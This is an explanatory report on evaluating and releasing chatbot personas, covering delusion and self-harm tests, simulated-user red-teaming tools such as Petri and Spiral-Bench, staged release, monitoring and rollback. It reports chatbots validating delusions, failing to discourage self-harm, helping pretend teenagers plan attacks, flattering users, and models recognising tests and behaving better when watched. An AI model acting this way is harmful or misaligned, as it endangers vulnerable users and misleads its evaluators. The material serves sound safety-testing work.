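*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the earlier conversation affects a model's replies. It used transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. For each user message, the researchers gave the tested model the real conversation up to that point and graded its reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with extracts of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the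 time with another 350 earlier messages included.

Part of this rise may come from the kind of conversation rather than its length, because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add. But after the team controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour, another 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of romantic or similar talk by about six. Sycophancy didn't clearly change.

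When a behaviour occurs can matter as much as how often it occurs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT in 20-turn conversations. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A test that stopped after four turns would have favoured GPT-4o.

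### People playing defined users

In the simplest design, a tester plays a particular user for a whole conversation. The team writes a brief that covers who the user is, what they want, what they reveal and when the tester should stop, and the tester improvises the rest. To make conversations comparable, testers can ask the same question at fixed points, such as turns 1, 15 and 30.

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots with pretend users. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios about planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the prompts included clues, such as racist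 remarks and misogynist slang, that a chatbot could use to decide how to answer. A request for someone's office address may be harmless by itself, so a chatbot has to connect it with what the user wrote earlier.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Character.AI helped in 83.3%, according to Straight Arrow, and the company has since told CNN that its new service for under-18s doesn't allow open-ended conversations. Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more often than they helped, but only Claude consistently discouraged violence, doing so in 76% of its responses. DeepSeek wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to CCDH's summary, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*.

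According to Gizmodo, the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. Press accounts also differ on the size of the test. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, reports nine chatbots, nine scenarios and more than 700 responses. If the 700 responses cover all ten chatbots and 18 scenarios, each chatbot gave about four per scenario, or roughly 72 in total. Claude's 76% would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if every response were independent. That is precise enough to show a serious problem at Perplexity, but not to rank chatbots with similar scores. Four responses per scenario would also be a short conversation, so the test reveals more about how chatbots use clues than about how they change over time.

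Longer conversations cost more, so testers usually hold fewer of them. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes one open-ended conversation with each of five popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI. One conversation can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

### One model plays the user and another grades

Automation makes it much easier to test chatbots over long conversations. Spiral-Bench, created by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests whether chatbots encourage delusions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* explains that it runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker", instructed to go along with the chatbot's ideas but not to introduce delusions itself. GPT-5 then checks each of the chatbot's replies for behaviours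 such as pushing back, praising the user or treating a delusion as true, and rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86 for safety at the launch in 2025, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of these conversations with each of two models in two settings. For half of them, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. The other half went through OpenAI's API, the connection that lets programs use a model directly. Two people graded every reply. The table's scores add up the strengths of all the behaviours they marked, so a single reply can score well above 3.

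| Model and setting | Harmful behaviour per reply | Protective behaviour per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

OpenAI describes these API versions as the models that ChatGPT uses, yet GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website. The website may add its own system prompt or filters, or switch to another model in sensitive conversations. Most automated tests use the API, so they can give misleading results about the product people talk to.

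Results also went out of date quickly. In August 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour through the API. By October, protective behaviour was far more common than harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's results had barely changed, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation. (The high launch score probably belongs to a separate version of GPT-5 for developers.)

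Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, covers a wider range of behaviour. A researcher gives an "auditor" model a short instruction, such as to play a patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip but who says nothing clearly implausible. The auditor writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and can invent tools for the tested model to use. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A "judge" model then picks out key passages and scores the whole transcript on 36 scales, including one for encouraging delusions.

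In *Petri* (2025), Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded, had the best results overall. Anthropic warns that Petri's scores are rarely meaningful alone, because they depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. They are better for comparing two versions of a system. A developer could therefore run Petri on the current and proposed personas, and have people read the transcripts in which the proposed one did worse.

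Petri normally tests a model that has no history with the user, but the auditor controls the context, so a team could fill it with months of stored notes. The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which can test a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software. That should reduce the gap Kirgis and colleagues found between the API and the website. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent.

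### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users don't write much like people. Anthropic told Petri's auditors, the models that play the user, to use lowercase and make mistakes, but the auditors still used "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a set of real chats, and "consciousness" 107 times as often. They also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and wrote with much stronger emotion. These differences could distort a test of persona drift, because Lu and colleagues found that emotional messages and questions about a model's inner experience tend to cause drift.

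The choice of simulated user also affects the results. *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did well with the post's own simulated users but badly on Spiral-Bench. A team that tests its chatbot with only one kind of simulated user may not learn how it treats other kinds.

Real delusional conversations can also last far longer than 20 turns. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some participants remained deluded for weeks, and conversations with affectionate or romantic themes tended to become extremely long. Spiral-Bench instructs its seeker to treat the whole conversation as a single sitting and not to claim to be doing things in the real world. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the seeker broke the second rule. It claimed to phone a crisis line, ride in an ambulance and arrive at a hospital while still chatting with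 GPT-5, which responded positively throughout.

DelusionEval replays real messages instead of inventing dialogue, so the user can't react to the new model. A better chatbot might have calmed the person at the third message, but the next test question still follows the old conversation. DelusionEval also selected harmful conversations, so almost any new set of replies would look better than the originals. When GPT-4o was tested on these conversations, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o itself. A developer should therefore compare a new model's replies with those the old model gives when retested, not with the original replies.

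### Can a model be trusted to grade?

In Kirgis and colleagues' test, GPT-5 agreed with each of the two human graders slightly more (a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the humans agreed with each other (about 0.4). The humans may have been inconsistent, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 was right. The two humans agreed fairly well about whether a reply suggested outside help (0.68), but much less about sycophancy (0.21) and hardly at all about harmful advice (0.09).

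Expert graders don't necessarily agree with each other. ITPro's *Does your AI need a psychologist? (part 2)* describes a 2026 Stanford study in which three psychiatrists showed low agreement about a chatbot's mental health responses, especially those about suicide and self-harm. Graders need specific questions, because "Did the reply tell the user to stop taking medication?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was the reply harmful?"

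Model graders can also favour models from the same developer. Anthropic found that GPT-5 judged OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. A developer can reduce these problems by using judges from several companies and checking a sample by hand.

Grading errors also make changes look smaller. Suppose a grader catches a share s of bad replies and wrongly flags a share f of good ones. If it makes errors at the same rates on two versions of a system, then:

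measured difference = (s − f) × true difference

With s = 0.70 and f = 0.05, if the true rate of misbehaviour triples from 2% to 6%, the measured rate rises by less than half, from 6.3% to 8.9%.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with the public. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to make its tests less obvious by having another model reject unrealistic messages before they reach the model under test. It also rewrites the scenarios with more convincing names and details. Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models recognised a test, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. Some models then missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was too well hidden.

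These figures cover only cases where a model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic expects its changes to reduce unstated recognition as well, but has no firm evidence of how much. This is one reason to test products with their real system prompts and software, and to keep monitoring them after release.

### How would a teach-then-test trial work?

None of these tests shows directly what a system learns from its users. To find out, a team can make two copies of the system, let testers shape one for a fixed period, then freeze both and ask them the same questions. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison of models' advice with and without two weeks of students' chats, but the students weren't trying to change the chatbot.

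The following protocol for Scout is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

1. **Write the questions.** Someone who won't take part in the teaching writes 25 questions and keeps them secret from the testers. In one, a member who skipped training wants Scout to agree that his captain is unreasonable. In another, a newcomer asks what offside means.
2. **Copy Scout.** The team sets up two identical Scouts, with the same model, system prompt and slang list, on private copies of the forum.
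3. **Teach one copy.** For 14 days, 40 adult volunteers use it from their own accounts, while a moderator approves slang as usual. Twenty behave like ordinary members, ten fish for praise and ten work together to make Scout cruel. The last group also tries to plant an invented insult. Nobody uses the other copy.
4. **Freeze both copies.** The team stops them from saving notes or slang, so that the test itself doesn't teach them anything.
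5. **Ask the questions.** The team asks all 25 from each of the 40 taught accounts, using a new chat for each question. It does the same from 40 empty accounts on the untouched copy, and from ten empty accounts on the taught copy.
6. **Grade the answers.** Graders decide whether each answer passes without knowing which copy it came from. The team first removes names and other details that would give this away.

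Suppose the failure rates are as follows.

| Testers | Accounts | Untouched copy | Taught copy | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | 20 | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Praise-seekers | 10 | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Hostile group | 10 | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
| All | 40 | 4% | 7% | 3 points |

The team has decided in advance to stop the release if any of these happens:

- The planted insult appears even once in an answer to one of the empty accounts on the taught copy.
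- The failure rate rises by more than five points in any group.
- The team can't be reasonably confident that the average rise is below five points.

The first rule tests whether what one user teaches the system changes its answers to other users. Nobody produced evidence of this kind for Tay. The empty accounts have no notes, so only shared material such as the slang list can affect their answers. If the insult would appear in 1% of such answers, there is still an 8% chance that the team would not see it in any of the 250 (0.99²⁵⁰).

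Scout breaks the second rule because of the hostile group, although its average rise is only three points. Ordinary members saw no change, so a trial without hostile testers could have missed the problem.

For the third rule, the team calculates the upper end of the 95% confidence interval:

upper limit = average rise + 1.96 × (standard deviation of the rises / √number of accounts)

If the rises for individual accounts have a standard deviation of eight points, the upper limit is 3 + 1.96 × 8/√40, or about 5.5 points, so Scout fails this rule too. The 40 in the formula is the number of accounts, not answers, because all 25 answers from one account depend on the same notes. Recruiting more testers therefore reduces the margin of error more than adding questions does.

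The third rule also prevents a team from passing a system just because the trial was too small to find anything. With four accounts and the same standard deviation, Scout would fail even if the average rise were zero. Such a rule would have settled how to treat OpenAI's inconclusive result for GPT-5.5 Instant on emotional reliance.

A two-week trial like this can't show the effects of two years of use. The ordinary chats in the taught accounts may also make the test questions seem more natural there, so the untouched copy might recognise the test more often and look safer than it is. If a developer retrains its model on users' ratings, it has to put the testers' ratings through the same training process, mixed with a realistic amount of other data. Otherwise ten trolls among 40 users could have far more influence than the same ten would among millions.

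Outside testers usually can't copy or freeze a commercial chatbot, but they can shape its personality on one account, leave a second account with no history, and ask both the same questions. Doing this on the same day makes it less likely that an unannounced update explains any difference in the answers.

### Who should do the testing?

Testers recruited quietly may behave better than the public, as Meta believed happened with BlenderBot. A team can compensate by recruiting people who know the audience and the insults it uses. For Scout, someone who has coached teenagers may be more useful than a security specialist. A small prize for the first tester to get the system to break a rule would also recreate some of the competition that drew people to Tay.

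Employers need to consider how this work affects testers. A person who spends two weeks getting a chatbot to be cruel has to read all of its cruel replies, and playing someone suicidal could be worse for a tester who has been suicidal. Testers should be able to refuse a role, change roles or stop without losing pay, and have somebody to talk to afterwards. Adults can play teenagers, as CCDH's researchers did. Simulated users can play some of the most distressing roles.

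Replaying real transcripts also spares testers from acting out a crisis, but it puts the original users' privacy at risk. Eight members of Moore's team checked the shorter extracts by hand for identifying details. The team couldn't reliably anonymise the longer versions, so it didn't release them.

Psychologists can make the pretend users more realistic and notice harms that other testers miss. ITPro describes a Brown University study in which peer counsellors and clinical psychologists identified 15 ethical risks in counselling by chatbots, including misleading expressions of empathy and poor handling of crises. These risks appeared even when prompts told the models to follow an established form of therapy. Taimur Ijlal, a security specialist quoted in the article, recommends tests in which pressure and conflicting instructions build up over many conversations. He also wants psychologists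 to have the authority to set test requirements and escalate serious concerns, which OpenAI's testers lacked when they had concerns about HH.

Treating a chatbot as a patient can mislead testers. For example, GPT-4 matched or beat people on several tests of understanding what others think, but struggled to recognise social blunders. A model that scores well on a test designed for people may lack the broader ability that the score would indicate in a person. Asking "Are you sure?" may also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, even though the question gives it no new evidence.

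An apology is equally weak evidence of change. If a tester tells Scout that it has been unkind, it may apologise and promise to do better. To find out whether its behaviour has improved, the tester has to open a new chat and ask the same questions.

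## How should release be staged, monitored and reversed?

Scout's teach-then-test trial involved 40 people for two weeks, so it could miss a fault that appears only among all 2,000 members or after a year. In a *staged release*, the developer widens access in steps, each depending on the results of the last, so that such a fault reaches few people before somebody notices it.

A football club is too small to need every step. Suppose instead that a companion app has a million users, remembers each of them and retrains its model on their ratings once a month. The developer wants to make the app's main character more playful. The figures in this plan are invented.

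| Stage | Who gets the new persona | Condition for moving on | Trigger for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed trial, 2 weeks | 40 briefed adults, ten of them hostile | It passes a teach-then-test trial | Something one tester taught it appears in another tester's chat |
| Opt-in testers, 8 weeks | 2,000 adult volunteers | Accounts with eight weeks of history fail the fixed questions at most two points more often than new ones | It encourages self-harm or violence even once |
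| Small share of traffic, 4 weeks | 10,000 adults chosen at random | Reviewers find no serious failure among 3,000 of them, so the true rate is probably below 0.1% | A serious failure, or twice the usual rate of complaints |
| General access, at 10%, 50%, then 100% | Everyone the app admits | Two weeks at each step without a trigger | Any earlier trigger, or a test score below the minimum set before release |

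The volunteers' stage is the longest because the system's memory of each person needs time to grow. A habit that takes six weeks to develop won't appear in a one-week test, however many people take part. But volunteers tend to like new things, so the third stage adds people who were happy with the old persona. Since they haven't volunteered, the developer should use this stage to look for harm, not to find out whether playfulness brings people back more often.

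The steps within general access matter too. OpenAI released its April 2025 update to all users in two days. If it had paused at 10% of users over the following weekend, about nine in ten would never have used that version, although complaints might also have taken longer to build up.

Releasing the system to a small share of users first limits the damage only if what they teach it stays within their group. If the developer uses their ratings to train everyone's next model, a fault can spread from 1% of users to all of them. A bot that posts in public, like Tay, can reach strangers from a single account, so its developer also has to limit its audience.

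### Should the system learn live or in batches?

Learning continuously from users undermines a staged release, because the model that passes one stage has changed before it enters the next. If the developer trains in batches instead, the public version stays the same while the developer screens recent conversations, trains a candidate on them and tests it. Cursor completes this cycle in about five hours, which is too short to find out whether an AI companion makes people dependent.

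Releasing changes in batches delays harmful changes, but it also delays fixes. A user who corrects a mistake may wait a month for the new version, so the developer needs a faster tool for emergencies, such as a filter or a change to the system prompt. Live changes are easier to justify when they affect only one person, who can see and undo them. For example, the app can save a user's new nickname immediately, but a joke it learned from him should be reviewed before other users hear it.

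Reviewers also need to compare each batch with the original release, not just the previous version. Suppose the character initially sides with users in 20% of the cases where they are wrong, and each monthly batch raises that rate by one percentage point. If the test can't detect a rise of less than three points, every batch passes when compared only with the previous one, and after a year the rate is 32%. A comparison with the original release would reveal the problem in the third month.

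### What must a developer keep for a rollback?

To reverse a release, the developer needs to restore the chatbot's earlier weights along with the system prompt, filters, settings and any shared material it had learned at that point, such as Scout's slang list. If the developer restores last month's weights but leaves this month's prompt in place, users get a combination that nobody has tested.

The ratings that caused the fault may also still be in the training data and could cause it again in the next batch. The developer needs a record of which ratings went into each version, so that it can leave out the bad ones and retrain.

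Memory is harder to repair. A flattering version might have noted that the groom is "a gifted comedian". The restored version will read that note and may flatter him because of it. Deleting every note from that period would fix this, but it would also delete the note about his nut allergy. If each note is labelled with the version that wrote it, the developer can review the suspect ones and keep the rest.

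Developers should keep several old versions and run current tests on all of them before choosing one to restore, since OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored a version that was itself too flattering. They should also rehearse the switch.

Keeping data conflicts with users' right to delete it. A person who deletes a chat expects it to disappear from the archive too. The developer can delete the archived copy and still restore the old weights, but may no longer be able to reproduce the training exactly.

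### How can a developer notice a gradual change?

The simplest way to monitor the system is to ask it the same questions every week and compare the answers. The developer should ask them from both new accounts and test accounts with long histories, and keep the questions out of the training data. When the developer revises a test, it should run the old and new tests on the same version of the system at least once. Otherwise a change in the test can look like a change in the persona. OpenAI warns that its mental health measurements may not be comparable over time because its measurement tools keep changing.

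Developers also need samples of real conversations, because fixed questions miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how often disturbing conversations were happening. It has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* points out that warning signs can be spread across a conversation or buried in ordinary talk, so reading isolated messages may not be enough.

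User reports are quick and cheap to collect, but people rarely report behaviour they enjoy. Users also report changes that the developer can't find. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that about 22% of discussions about models mentioned personality drift within a supposedly stable version. Some of these users may have noticed an unannounced update or the effect of a long chat, and others may have been mistaken. A public, dated list of changes would help users and developers tell these explanations apart.

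Monitoring takes away some of users' privacy. People who confide in an AI companion don't expect an employee to read what they wrote. A program can search conversations first, so that staff read only those it flags and a small random sample, with names removed. The developer should tell users about this in advance, record who reads what, and exclude temporary chats from monitoring. These limits also mean the developer will miss some problems. For example, if people in a crisis prefer temporary chats, the sample will make users look healthier than they are.

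### How many users must reviewers check to find a rare harm?

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which was about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users in October 2025. But a reviewer could read the conversations of a thousand users and easily find no such cases.

If a share p of users has a problem, the chance that a random sample of n users includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the sample must therefore have

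n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| What reviewers are looking for | Share | Random sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| A problem that affects one user in a hundred | 1% of users | 299 users |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.15% of users | 1,996 users |
| Possible psychosis or mania (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.07% of users | 4,279 users |
| The same signs in single messages (OpenAI's estimate) | 0.01% of messages | 29,956 messages |

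These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise 70%, they need about 6,100 users instead of 4,279 to have the same chance of spotting one.

Detecting that a problem has become more common takes far more users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.14% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer must compare about 34,000 users of each version. The third stage of the companion app's release has only 10,000 users, among whom the developer would expect seven cases at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one. Chance could easily hide that difference, so the developer has to keep monitoring during general access.

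Automatic detection reduces how much people have to read but produces many false alarms. Suppose a program catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom have the signs, it would find 630 of those 700 but also flag 9,993 other people, so about 94% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease.

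False alarms also make the 0.07% figure uncertain. A program that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce that figure even if nobody were ill, while missed cases would make it too low. Some mental health professionals told the New York Times that the company may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. The two figures are compatible, since most people who are prone to it won't show signs in a given week. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT.

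Developers can find more cases by sampling the users they think are most at risk. If the heaviest 5% of users include half the cases, the rate among them is 0.7%, and a sample of 427 is enough. Developers should also keep a smaller random sample of all users, in case their guess about who is at risk is wrong.

Some harms are too rare to find in any sample of practical size. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters probably missed others, but even several thousand would be hard to find among 800 million users. Families and doctors see such cases directly, so a developer should give them an easy way to report one and have someone investigate every report.

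### What happens when a correction takes away a persona people liked?

In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) explains that the change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt rejected by a partner. Others said the company had "lobotomised" their companions. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes the removal as temporary.

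Something similar happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 and cut off most users' access to the old model. Users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o, according to Kirgis and colleagues. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October its chief executive promised a version with more of the old personality. OpenAI then set GPT-4o's final retirement for 13 February 2026.

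In *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues compared these two events using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

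| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing a companion that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

On Replika's forum, negative posts stayed above their earlier level on 29 of the next 30 days.

The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. In the main one, Replika users imagined losing their companion, a favourite app, a car, a pet and several other things. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that they expected to mourn the companion more than anything except the pet, but not to be much more disappointed by its loss. This suggests that the reaction was closer to grief than to a customer's complaint. People can misjudge how they would feel, but in a survey taken soon after Replika's real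 change, users who thought their companion had become someone else also mourned more and reported worse mental health.

The Reddit figures describe posts, not people. If contented users post less after an update and angry ones post more, the negative share rises even if nobody changes their mind. Harvard Gazette notes that Reddit users choose to take part and may be unusually heavy users, and that words such as "depressed" are not a diagnosis. De Freitas himself expects the average person to react less strongly. The two events also can't show how much advance notice helps. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand, whereas Replika gave no warning, but the products and the changes were different too. (Advertising a new model is also not the same as warning people that they will lose the old one.)

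### Do notice and transition periods help?

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down an AI companion, changed its model or restricted what people could do with it. In 20 of them, users had no adequate notice. In 22, they got no practical help, such as a way to export their chats or keep using the old model.

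The team had enough data to study 19 of these events, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. Programs classified the language, and the team compared each forum with its own earlier trend, using three unrelated forums to account for wider changes. After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These increases are relative, so if 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before an event, about 1.1% would afterwards. The data are also compatible with no change in expressions of suicidal thoughts.

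The odds of suicidal language rose by 46% more when a change removed or restricted something that had supported the relationship than when it did not. The odds of lonely language rose by 49% more when the company gave no practical help. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the plausible range for the second is 7% to 108%. Do and colleagues also left out most changes that hadn't provoked a documented backlash, so a typical update probably does less harm than these events did.

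Poor notice had no clear immediate effect, though there were weak signs that depressive language increased more in the following days. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others that found that warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss. Giving notice takes little effort, so this finding is reason enough to do it, but a company shouldn't assume that an announcement is sufficient. The companion app Soulmate told users about a week before it closed and offered none of the practical help that the team looked for. When Inflection moved its chatbot Pi towards business customers, it at least gave users a tool to export their conversations.

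Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* that no platform had deliberately designed how a companion should end. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of their paper on OpenAI's user forum, lists advance notice, a gradual wind-down, readable copies of chats and a clear statement of whether the change is permanent. The last is easy to overlook, but vague reassurance can make things worse, because people who think a loss is reversible may spend weeks trying to recreate the old personality from archived chats.

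### When does safety outweigh continuity?

Developers can often remove a danger without replacing the whole persona. If a companion gives bad advice about medication, the developer can correct that immediately and leave its name, memories and sense of humour alone. To decide what else to preserve, the developer can ask users what they would miss most. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people judge whether a robot or other embodied AI is still "the same" by how they recognise it, how it usually behaves and what they have been through together, and that some details matter much more than others. Nobody has fully tested this theory, but it gives developers a reason not to treat all memories and habits as equally important.

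As another partial measure, ChatGPT moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model, even if the user chose a different one. Users keep their preferred persona for everyday talk, but some complained to OpenAI that the switch interrupted established conversations. It can also happen just when a person is upset.

Sometimes a developer has to choose between a quick change and a gentle one. If the old version does harm h each week, and a transition of T weeks would prevent harm c that an abrupt change would cause, the transition is worthwhile when

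h × T < c

Suppose the old persona contributes to 20 serious crises a week, and removing it abruptly would cause 50 crises that a gradual change would prevent. During a two-week transition, the old persona would contribute to 40 crises, fewer than the 50 prevented, but over three weeks it would contribute to 60. A developer will rarely know these numbers, and a shorter transition may prevent fewer crises. Still, this comparison helps explain why a change of tone can wait for months but encouragement of suicide has to stop immediately. Harm to children or strangers should weigh especially heavily, because they may get no benefit from the old persona. Even when the developer has to act at once, it can explain what it did the same day, let people export their chats and tell them where to get help.

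Keeping an old version available helps users who dislike a new style, but it is a poor solution when the old persona is itself dangerous, because the most attached users are the most likely to return to it. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because its potential harms were hard to reduce. A developer that does keep an old version available should close it to new users, set an end date and monitor it as closely as the current one.

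Protest alone doesn't show that the old version was good for people. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. But users also had other reasons to object. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment and 13% described relying on the model for work, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The loss of choice also helped set off the protest, and a developer can restore some choice of style without restoring the model.

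Developers can also make later corrections less painful for users by encouraging less attachment. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* describes a University of Surrey study in which people felt more vulnerable when a companion seemed to need them or expressed sadness at their absence, and when they thought the company had more control over the companion. These were associations, so they don't prove that the companion's behaviour caused the feeling. Still, a developer loses little by leaving out expressions of need or sadness and telling new users that the persona will change. Users probably wouldn't grieve if Scout's moderators removed its slang, because Scout's job was to introduce newcomers to other members.

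## Who can stop a release, and what does the law require?

The football club's moderators could stop Scout's release with a single objection. OpenAI's testers could not block HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, and managers overruled them. A product team, a board inside the company, an ethics board outside it, or a regulator could hold a veto over a release.

| Who holds the veto | Independence | Access to information | Expertise | Power to block |
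|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Low, because a delay hurts its own targets | Complete | Strong on the product, often weak on psychology | Full, until a manager overrules it |
| Internal board | Limited, because members work for the people they may need to stop | Good, if teams bring it everything | Broad in a large company | Depends on executives respecting it |
| Independent ethics board | High, unless the company can dismiss its members | Whatever the company shows it | Can include clinicians, parents and users | None, unless a contract or funder grants it |
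| Regulator | High | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often scarce | Strongest, but often available only after release |

The main reason to move the veto away from the product team is that the team doesn't bear all the harm from a bad release. In the example about HH, where a bad release did 20 times as much harm as a delay, it was better to wait if the probability of a fault was above 5%. Suppose the team bears the full harm of a delay but only a tenth of the harm to users. To the team, a bad release is then only twice as harmful as a delay, which raises the threshold to 50%. It would therefore release a version with a 40% chance of a serious fault.

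A regulator may have the opposite bias, because people will blame it for approving a harmful product but may never notice that it delayed a good one. If it counts all of the harm but only a tenth of the loss from delay, it will block any version with more than a 0.5% chance of being harmful, including one that is 99% likely to be fine.

An outside board can balance these interests better, but companies rarely have to obey one. In 2022 the police-equipment maker Axon asked its AI ethics board about a trial of drones armed with Tasers, and a majority voted against it. Axon announced such drones anyway. The company paused the project only after nine members resigned, a form of pressure that a board can use only once.

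### Did the Deployment Safety Board control Bing?

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. In a 2023 submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release. Their teams prepare a file for the board on the risks they have found, measured and reduced. GPT-4 went through this process, and Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product.

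Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. It also says that in the winter of 2022 he told them the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave similar evidence about India in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Courthouse News, she saw the launch there as a sign that OpenAI wasn't upholding its safety processes.

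Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports a related complaint by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that some staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. It had earlier told Semafor that its chat tests in India began in late 2020 and used "earlier models". The accounts of the India tests don't necessarily conflict, since a test that began with an old model could later have switched to GPT-4. But the public statements don't show which model people in India were using at each stage.

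The trial produced warnings, whichever model it used. Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports that by late November 2022, more than two months before Bing's chatbot launched in the West, testers were describing familiar-sounding problems on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. A board that had asked for a report on the Indian trial before approving the wider launch would have had a good chance of learning about them.

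A board like this depends on executives to bring releases to it and to report its decisions accurately. A company can reduce the first dependence by building the veto into its release software, so that nobody can release a new model to the public, even in a small test, until the board has approved it. To reduce the second, the board can send its decisions straight to the directors. Toner would then have known from the start that two of the three enhancements had no approval.

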